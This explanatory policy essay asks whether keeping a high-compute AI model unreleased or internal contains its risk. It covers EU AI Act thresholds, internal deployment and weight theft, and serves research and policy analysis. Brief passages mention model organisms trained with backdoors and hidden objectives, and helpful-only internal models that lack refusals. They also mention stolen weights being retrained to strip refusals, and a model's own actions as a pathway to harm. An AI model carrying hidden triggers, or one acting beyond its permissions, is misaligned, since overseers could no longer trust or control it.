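# Whether keeping a high-compute AI model unreleased or internal contains its risk

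## The compute threshold and the kinds of unreleased model

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer has extra legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California lawmakers set theirs at 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold, and tells the regulator that nobody outside the company will ever use it. A rival trains a model with the same amount of compute and sells access to it. It is unclear whether the two companies should have the same duties. The answer depends largely on what training compute measures and what the first company's promise covers.

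### What the threshold measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Because training compute is a total, a small cluster of chips running for a year can use the same amount as a large one running for a month.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate it. One starts from the design of the model. For a large language model of the ordinary dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the approximation is

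C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets, also called weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct each parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text lands exactly on the company's 3 × 10^25.

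The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that peak they achieve in practice. In one example, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 chip and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 70 days to reach 3 × 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way, so the company's figure could be between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold.

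The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out compute used for safety testing, for experiments that taught their staff something but contributed nothing directly to the model, and for training a parent model whose outputs a new model learns from.

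### From a number to a set of duties

The legislators used compute as a stand-in for capability. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, concerns general-purpose models, roughly those that can handle a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Such a model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it on other grounds. Under Article 51(2), a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. In the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a model and places it on the market.

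Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the string of firms that build on a model. The definition therefore combines what a model can do with how far its effects travel, two things that the company's promise separates.

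The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, attractive mainly because developers can estimate it easily. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them well under, and that these include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the strongest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Even so, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can't be dismissed as too small to matter at the end of 2026. Anthropic now wants regulators to use 10^25 where it once accepted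 10^26 as a starting point.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the compute figure, to two significant digits, and the method used to estimate it. Because developers reserve chips and money long before training begins, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts, so the notice can fall due before the model exists. Any promise about the model that accompanies such an early notice is a statement of intent, made before anyone has measured the model's abilities.

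The European Commission's *General FAQ* groups the extra duties into four. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, and mitigate them, for example by filtering the model's answers or limiting who may use it. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm. It must also protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, against theft and misuse.

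These duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission interprets as beginning with the main training run. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after launch, is part of the same lifecycle. An internal version and the public version developed from it are legally the same model.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

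When it files its notice, a provider may also argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The company with the 3 × 10^25 model could try that, or it could argue that the Act does not cover a model it never puts on the market.

Either way, the regulator starts from what the company declares. Several civil society groups complained about this to EU leaders in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their open letter, which urges the EU to build the capacity to check providers' declarations, including those about compute use. An inspector could compare a compute figure with chip records and electricity bills. No comparable record exists for a claim that nobody outside the company will ever use the model, because that claim is mostly about the future.

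### Three questions about containment

A regulator who knows that a model is "unreleased" knows only that the public cannot access it. Containment is a stronger condition. A model is contained when outsiders cannot reach it, it cannot reach outside systems, and both restrictions last.

People can have different levels of access to a model. Some can send it text and read the reply. Others can also rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model anywhere and retrain it at will. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts the metered and logged interface that outside customers typically get with the access some employees have, which can extend to the model's instructions, behavioural guidelines and tool connections. The paper adds that the user may be another AI system, as when one model decides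 which others to call. Outsiders also include people who get in without permission, so who can reach a model depends on the company's security as much as on whom it authorizes.

Researchers use the word "affordances" for the resources and openings through which a system can affect the world. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into permissions to read, write and execute. Permission to read might cover the company's code or data from its sensors. Permission to write lets a system create new tools. Permission to execute lets it push code into a live repository, call an outside service, or direct a person or a robot to carry out a task. A model answering questions on an isolated computer has almost none of these affordances. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that the most advanced internal systems will have several at once, because a system that does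 machine-learning research needs computing power to run experiments, software to analyse them, and internet access, which already connects it to the outside, to read the latest papers.

Duration is the easiest of the three to neglect. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and finished its speech model Voice Engine more than a year before making it available outside the company. A company eventually decides on and announces releases like these, but changes inside the company can be harder to date. Kwon and Casper describe a model that moves from experiment to everyday reliance with no clear moment of deployment. They also imagine a system that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools through February. By March its abilities may differ substantially from those assessed in January, although each change looked minor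 at the time. The answers in a company's notice can go out of date in the same way, even if nobody has broken a promise.

### Five kinds of unreleased model

Put to actual practice, the three questions separate at least five situations that all go by the name "unreleased".

| Kind of unreleased model | Who can reach it | What it can reach | How long the answers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and never run | Staff with access to the storage | Nothing while it sits idle | Until someone loads or copies the weights |
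| Studied by a small research team | A few named researchers | Often only a closed test environment | For the length of the project |
| Deployed internally for real work | Many employees, and sometimes other AI systems | Company code, data and computing clusters, perhaps the internet | Indefinitely, though permissions may grow |
| Awaiting release | Staff and testers | Whatever the tests and any internal work call for | Until the launch |
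| Shared with selected partners | Named outsiders as well as staff | Whatever the partners connect it to | As long as the partners keep to their terms and keep it secure |

A stored model is the kind of unreleased model most like a document in a safe. Developers save copies at intervals during training, and a company may also finish a model and shelve it. The file does nothing by itself, but it contains all of the model's abilities.

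Some models under study are ones no company would want to sell. Safety researchers deliberately train "model organisms" to have a particular fault so they can examine how it arises and how to remove it. Other teams trace how an ordinary model computes its answers. In both cases, few people are involved and the model usually isn't used for practical tasks.

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it, which might also cover a model that is only being studied. Kwon and Casper define it more narrowly: an internally deployed system is operational, performing tasks and generating value, while a system in development is not. Their definition is more useful here because a model needs permissions to do its work that it can do without during development. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,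 as reporting that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. An older example from Stix and colleagues is TestGen-LLM, a tool that Meta used only in-house, on the code of Instagram and Facebook. Its work went into two of the most widely used products in the world, although no customer had access to the tool itself.

Outsiders can now see from developers' charts that some unreleased models exist and roughly how strong they are. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet, picked out three points on them with the label "internal models", dated August, September and November. OpenAI had charted an unreleased November model two weeks earlier. The charts don't show whether these models are waiting for a launch, writing code or sitting in storage, and the answers to all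 three questions depend on that.

Some developers may use models internally without planning to release them. The founders of Safe Superintelligence announced that the company has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues think the company would very likely keep every earlier model to itself, so it could use those models internally for years.

The word "unreleased" fits least well when a company shares a model with selected partners, such as early customers, outside evaluators or a government agency. People still use the word because the public has no access, but the developer now depends on the partners to be careful with the model too.

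One set of weights can also belong to several of these kinds. A company may keep a backup copy in storage, give a second to its safety team, use a third to write software, and let a partner try the same model through an interface. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems fork easily, with one assessed model giving rise to variants that develop separately. A regulator asking about a model therefore needs an answer that covers every copy and variant.

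### Purpose, access and capability

Developers who want lighter treatment tend to describe a model as "research-only" or "unreleased". The first term describes what the developer intends people to do with the model and the second describes who can use it, though the two are easily mistaken for synonyms.

Restricting a model to research is different from keeping it internal. A developer can post a model's weights online for anybody to download under a licence that permits only research, a type of restriction that the Commission's guidelines discuss. A company can also keep a model strictly in-house and use it to moderate content, analyse users' private behaviour or tune the algorithm that holds their attention. Kwon and Casper list all of these as possible internal uses, and none is research in any ordinary sense. Research itself can mean anything from a team tracing how a model does arithmetic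 to a fleet of AI agents designing the company's next model.

A model's abilities depend on its training and on the tools and computing power it has when it runs, so keeping it unreleased or internal doesn't make it less capable. Anthropic's November model, still unreleased, scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company sells. Laboratories can also measure a good deal before anyone outside sees a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one such measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model compresses text. Researchers use it to forecast how strong the model will be. The threshold in Article 51(2) is likewise based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is the same whether or not the developer releases it.

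An internal version of a model may well have fewer safeguards than a public one. Before a launch, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters and usage limits. Some of these safeguards may be missing inside the company, where researchers work with base models, which have not had this training, and "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including a harmful one. Stix and colleagues explain that the gap might persist because safeguards often reduce a model's capability somewhat, and staff want to keep it. The company also has less reputation to lose over a tool its customers never see. Kwon and Casper add that internal users are known employees, so the company can accept risks that it would not accept with anonymous customers.

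It is hard for outsiders to establish how often internal models run with reduced safeguards. Kwon and Casper write that they "often" do. Stix and colleagues are more careful and call their comparison speculative because outsiders lack insight, though they treat work with helpful-only models as current industry practice. A regulator therefore cannot safely infer an internal model's safeguards from those on its public counterpart.

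### The argument for lighter treatment

The company with the 3 × 10^25 model can put its case in four steps.

1. A model's large-scale risk comes from outside access.
2. An unreleased model has no outside access.
3. That state is secure and lasting.
4. So its risk is contained, and it deserves lighter treatment.

The argument that keeping a model internal contains its risk starts from the claim that large-scale harm needs many users, or at least one malicious user, and that these are found outside the company. This reasoning matches that of product regulation, which has long assumed that risks emerge from external use and imposes duties when a product enters the market. Kwon and Casper trace current AI rules back to this approach.

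Testing the argument requires a definition of "outside access". The term could cover only people gaining access to the model, whether as customers, partners or thieves, or it could also cover the model acting on systems that belong to others. The wider definition makes the argument stronger, because a model with no outside access in that sense satisfies the first two questions about containment at once. It also requires the company to vouch for the model's permissions as well as for who can access it.

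The second step states a present fact that a regulator could in principle check for each copy of the model. The third is a forecast about security, staff, business plans and who will control the company in five years. The conclusion relies on an unstated principle that duties should shrink as risk shrinks. Most supporters of compute thresholds already accept some version of this principle, since thresholds exempt small models for the same reason.

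"Lighter treatment" could take any of three legal forms, all of which save the company money and effort but leave the regulator with different amounts of information. The first is a scope exclusion, under which the law does not apply to the model, so there is no presumption to rebut and the developer need not even report that the model exists. The second is a successful rebuttal, after which the law still applies but the model leaves the class of models with systemic risk. In this case the developer has at least given the regulator a compute figure and its reasons. Under the third, the model stays in that class with reduced duties for its developer, who must continue to answer the regulator's questions for as long as it keeps the model.

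## The case for treating unreleased models more lightly

Few people argue explicitly that a developer should have fewer duties because it keeps a large model internal. Most support for this view comes from groups with other concerns, such as banks that want to use chatbots in-house and academics worried about paperwork. Their positions provide four separate arguments, so a developer could still succeed with one if another failed.

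### Harm at scale needs reach

The company with the 3 × 10^25 model has a good first argument in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to reach and the value chain. A model that no other firm builds on appears to have no value chain for a risk to spread along. In Recital 111, legislators added that thresholds could take account of how a provider will place a model on the market and how many users it may affect.

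*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model and explains how it can lead to harm. If a chatbot leans slightly against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, or gives misleading answers about climate change, a single conversation hardly matters, but over millions of users the small effects can shift what a society believes. The study also cites Annex XIII of the Act, under which the Commission presumes a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An unreleased model has no such users, and a bias that only the developer's staff encounter can't sway an electorate.

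Business groups make a related argument about use. BSA (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 53, the bill that became California's law on the most advanced models. It objected that regulating the largest models ignores the context in which companies deploy them, since the same model may support critical infrastructure and suggest recipes. Three months earlier, in reply to the Commission's consultation on general-purpose models, BSA (2025) had asked for a flexible, risk-based approach instead of rigid compute thresholds. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) favored prohibiting certain applications and punishing bad actors, "not regulating the development of the actual ...". R Street (2025), a think tank, published a joint letter in which several associations made the same argument against New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law. None of these groups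 singles out unreleased models, but if the risk lies in how people use a model, a model that no outsider uses should pose little risk.

But reach is only one of the two sources of impact in that definition, so a model can qualify without it. Röttger and colleagues themselves doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe, and they associate the catastrophic cases, such as new cyber or biological threats, with capability. One skilled user may be enough to cause such a catastrophe, and that user could be an employee or someone who stole the model.

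### Product law normally starts with supply

Under ordinary EU product rules, as set out in the Commission's Blue Guide, a manufacturer that makes something for its own use has not placed it on the market. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), submitted to the same Commission consultation, relies on this rule. AFME represents banks and other firms in wholesale finance, and its members believe that a company providing a model to another entity in the same corporate group is not supplying the EU market. This argument defends internal use more directly than the letters about California and New York do, but AFME's members had in mind tools such as internal chatbots, which are very different from a frontier developer's research agents.

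It makes sense for regulatory duties to begin when a product is supplied, because that is when it reaches people who did not make it and cannot easily inspect it. Regulators can also see a launch and date it. If duties began much earlier, they would apply to many unfinished projects that never become products.

Some scholars extend the argument to science, on the grounds that products come from industry and research does not. Wernick and Meding (2025) reject this view in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, arguing that the Act is more than a product safety law because it also protects people's fundamental rights.

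The own-use rule makes most sense when the maker is also the person at risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from the model-evaluation group METR, accepts that testing before launch suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but argues that merely possessing a powerful model can endanger the public, as possessing a dangerous pathogen can. Regulators often step in before any sale when outsiders bear the risk. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before and during testing.

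### Research needs room to build dangerous models

Model organisms, which safety researchers deliberately train to be faulty, are the clearest case for this argument. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives several examples. One group trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, then gave them safety training to see whether the backdoor survived. Another gave a model a hidden objective and then audited it. Requiring developers to remove such faults immediately would ruin the experiments, and releasing the models would be reckless. Keeping them in the laboratory is the responsible choice, so it seems perverse to impose the duties of a commercial launch on developers who do so.

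Pistillo finds a precedent in the EU's chemicals regulation. Researchers who use less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, are exempt from some of the regulation's duties. Controlled conditions might mean that only qualified people have access to the substance and that the laboratory collects its waste. Pistillo suggests that the rules may be lighter because an accident in a properly controlled experiment is likely to do less damage.

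EU legislators accepted the general principle, writing in the AI Act's *Recital 25* that the law "should respect freedom of science". They exempted some research, though lawyers disagree about how much. Wernick and Meding want clearer exemptions. They fear that university researchers will have to follow the same rules as Meta or Google without the time, money or expertise, and note that a draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models added roughly 50 pages of requirements. Two German industry associations also want clarity. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025) lists it among its proposed changes, and BDI warns that Europe otherwise risks delaying safety-relevant evaluations of models.

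These positions offer only limited support to a developer that promises to keep its model internal. Wernick and Meding mainly want to protect researchers who publish their models. BDI wants the exemption to cover real-world testing before a product reaches the market, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a model under laboratory control.

The chemicals precedent also limits quantity, and a model that uses 10,000 chips for weeks is hardly at laboratory scale. A company can describe work on its next commercial model as research. Wernick and Meding themselves warn against reading the exemptions so broadly that they weaken companies' duties.

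### Credit for holding a model back

Suppose a company finds that its new model is alarmingly good at breaking into computer networks and considers keeping it from the public. If the law imposes the same duties either way, the company loses all sales of the model by withholding it and saves nothing on compliance. On this view, legislators who want companies to withhold dangerous models should make withholding them cheaper than releasing them.

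Whether this incentive changes a company's decision depends on how much the release is worth. Let D be the cost of the extra duties, and let V be the profit the company expects from releasing the model, after allowing for lawsuits and damage to its reputation but before subtracting D. If the duties apply to every model above the threshold, the company gains by releasing whenever V is greater than zero. If they apply only to released models, it gains only when V is greater than D. The credit therefore changes the decision only for models with a V between zero and D. For example, with invented figures, duties costing €10 million would lead a company to shelve a model with a V of €4 million but not one with a V of €1 billion. The credit is likely to matter more for prototypes and minor models than for the flagship models that worry regulators most.

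Some developers hold models back anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, with selected companies and kept it from the public. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, attributes this to caution and thinks competitors are unlikely to be as careful. A credit for holding models back would target those competitors, but they are also the companies most likely to release a valuable model however heavy the duties.

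California's legislators slightly eased SB 53's disclosure rules for unreleased models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and one change removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Large developers instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

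Kwon and Casper describe how the incentive could backfire. If oversight concentrates on released models, companies may keep their most capable models internal, where regulators see the least. A company that profits mainly from using a model in-house would also get the credit while giving up very little.

### What non-release prevents

Keeping a model unreleased prevents some kinds of harm more reliably than most safeguards do, most importantly mass misuse by the public. METR's examples of harm from outsiders include criminals using a model's interface for cybercrime and knowledge of weapons of mass destruction spreading widely. The public can't send requests to an unreleased model, so preventing this misuse doesn't depend on filters that may miss some harmful requests.

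Keeping a model unreleased also protects consumers from bad advice and biased answers that they would otherwise get directly from it. And it prevents rivals from copying the model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, so preventing distillation protects the public as well as the developer's business.

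How much these benefits matter depends on how much of the model's total risk comes from public access. For each pathway to harm, the expected harm is the probability that something goes wrong, p, multiplied by the damage if it does, h. With six pathways the total is

H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p₆h₆

The following example uses invented figures to apply this to two models over five years. Model A is a chatbot for the general public, which the company's staff use only for drafting and simple questions. Model B is a research agent with wide permissions on the company's computing clusters, which the company would sell only to a few vetted customers, if at all. Both took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

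| Expected harm, € million (invented) | A, released | A, unreleased | B, released | B, unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public misuse | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Theft | 8 | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| Internal misuse | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| The model's own actions | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Effects of internal research | 5 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| Later release | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **28** | **100** | **91** |

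The €8 million for theft of Model A, for instance, is a 1% chance of €800 million in damage. The figures for later release are based on the assumptions that there is a 20% chance the company releases the model after all within the five years, and that better safeguards have by then halved the harm from public misuse. The expected harm from later release is therefore a tenth of the harm the company avoided by waiting.

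Keeping the model unreleased removes 72% of expected harm for Model A and 9% for Model B. The share removed is (P − L) / T, where P is the harm from public misuse, L is the harm from later release, and T is the total harm from the released model. A regulator who knew only the models' training compute, and had the same promise from both companies, could not tell which result applied to which model.

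The formula assumes that keeping a model unreleased doesn't affect the other four pathways. In practice, it might reduce the risk of theft, because fewer servers would hold the weights, but it might also increase other risks. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and an internal model gets no public scrutiny. If this raised the harm from Model B's own actions from €20 million to €30 million, the total for the unreleased model would be €101 million, slightly more than if the company had released it.

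### Reduced risk and contained risk

Even for Model A, non-release reduces the risk without containing it. The remaining €28 million comes from pathways that a promise not to release the model leaves open. Containing the risk also depends on security, the model's permissions and how long both hold.

The percentage of harm removed also doesn't show how much is left. If Model A were ten times as dangerous on every pathway, non-release would still remove 72% of its expected harm, but the remaining €280 million would be almost three times Model B's total after a release.

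A reduction in risk may still justify dropping the duties that address the part that has gone. For example, a company with no outside users does not need to filter answers for them, but it still needs to protect the weights. METR researchers note that a company can stop public misuse by taking the model offline and internal misuse by ending internal use. But unless its security is strong, somebody could steal the weights for as long as a copy exists, even if the company never runs the model again.

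## Theft and leakage of model weights

The company with the 3 × 10^25 model could keep its promise and still lose control of the model. Its argument depends on the model staying where it is, and a thief can take the weights without the company noticing.

### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

When customers use a model through a company's interface, it runs on the company's own machines, so the company can cap their usage, watch for misuse, close their accounts or withdraw the model from everyone. The company has none of these controls over a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The thief can retrain the copy to remove its refusals. If the model was unreleased, retraining may be unnecessary, because the stolen file could be one of the helpful-only versions that staff use, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. The company also cannot recall the copy, and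 deleting the original would not remove it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND (2024), concentrates on the weights because using stolen weights takes much less than rebuilding a model. Rebuilding one from scratch requires the data, algorithms and chips that went into it, and the report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only hardware to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. Many engineers know the architecture, and the thief might work it out from the weights.

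A thief could run a stolen model on modest hardware. If the company's model has 500 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes, the file is one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would have some memory to spare for running it. Training the model took 10,000 such chips about 70 days. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 10^12 operations in total, so a thief could generate a billion tokens with about one thirty-thousandth of the training compute.

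Hardware still limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. Two servers might be enough for a criminal group that wants help breaking into networks, but running thousands of copies of the model on a research programme would take a data centre of the kind that governments and large rivals have. A thief with only a few servers is therefore dangerous mainly where a small amount of skilled work can do great damage.

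### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Lone professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
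| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Attacks that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of attacks that such a state puts first |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 and SL2. RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, while an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of the attackers at its level.

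In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that many organisations already had many of the measures in place, especially those for the lower levels. It did not assign a level to any developer. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority.

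SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that has only reached SL2. A promise not to release a model does not protect against them, because the company has already given them access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. To ease this conflict, RAND proposes letting staff work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

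### Where developers stand in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's SL3. The report, as relayed in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". If so, their defences may stop criminals but probably not a determined government.

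Anthropic disputes how the newspaper described the assessments, objecting that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair reason to treat the exact level as an estimate. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic similarly conceded that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and that no other frontier developer's was either. It classed sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown flaws, as out of scope for its current safeguards.

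Even so, developers are spending heavily on security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses the company's Superintelligence Lab. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs, and that governments or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Most of these measures target insider threats, so they are part of reaching SL3 properly.

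Stronger security would slow the companies down. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta notes that these steps could delay new models. RAND had also expected SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the levels below it. A developer in a race bears all the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

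Faisal reports that on 2 December, that same week, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to the encryption that protects data worldwide. Even if a company keeps such a discovery secret, someone who stole the model behind it might be able to reproduce it.

### The record so far

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within days, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D approximation, that took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, about an eighteenth of today's European threshold.

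RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. It cites news reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. An employee of one of Mistral's early customers had posted that model online. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are mainly evidence of the risk of sharing models with selected partners. They are weaker evidence of how well a company can protect weights that never leave its own machines.

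Intruders have also got into OpenAI at least twice, though no weights are known to have been stolen. Early in 2023, a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that no training data, algorithms or customer data are believed to have been exposed. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties. The New York Times broke the news more than a year later.

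In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security firm, got into OpenAI's private code repository with help from Anthropic's Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), and OpenAI paid them for the find. *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (张), an article on a Chinese financial news site, relays the Wall Street Journal's account. The repository holds closely guarded algorithms that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but people familiar with it say it contains no weights. The researchers read some files and stopped when they realised the material might be sensitive. OpenAI has fixed the flaws and describes what they read as limited.

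Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, one of several cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage. A listening device can pick up conversations about a model but can't copy its weights.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from the company that built it. But the public record would probably miss the most serious thefts. RAND points out that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed knew of major state operations that had never become public. Weights might still be harder to steal than messages or code because they take up terabytes, and RAND expects a company to notice or block a transfer of that size more easily.

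Intruders did reach know-how in 2023 and July 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to know-how. It is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. A thief with only know-how must still pay to train a model, so the harm is less immediate than if weights were stolen. But a rival with enough chips could use it to build something close to the unreleased model, and a promise about the original would not bind that rival.

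### The chance of theft over time

A small monthly risk adds up for as long as the company keeps the weights. Suppose the chance of theft in any month is 0.5%, a figure assumed purely for illustration. The chance of getting through one month safely is then 0.995, and the chance of getting through n months is 0.995 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one theft is what remains:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

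That comes to about 3% after six months and 11% after two years. The table adds a lower and a higher monthly rate.

| Months held | 0.1% a month | 0.5% a month | 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 21.5% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 11.3% | 38.4% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 26.0% | 70.2% |

Here n is the number of months that a copy of the weights exists, even in storage. If the company deletes every copy it holds, n stops increasing, but deletion does not help if somebody else already has the file.

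The assumed rate of theft can change the verdict on a model. In the earlier example, Model A, the public chatbot, had a 1% chance of theft over five years, or about 0.017% a month. If the rate were 0.5% a month, with the same model and the same promise, the five-year chance would be 26%, and the expected harm from theft would rise from €8 million to €208 million. Total expected harm would then be €300 million if the model were released and €228 million if it were not, so keeping it unreleased would remove 24% of the expected harm instead of 72%.

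Nobody knows how often model weights are stolen, and a clean public record doesn't settle it. Suppose five developers had each held frontier weights for three years, or 180 developer-months in all. If each developer had a 0.5% chance of a theft each month, there would be a 41% chance that none of them had suffered one. At 2% a month the chance would be only 3%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a rate that high if every theft became public. If only one theft in four did, the chance of a clean public record at 2% would again be about 41%.

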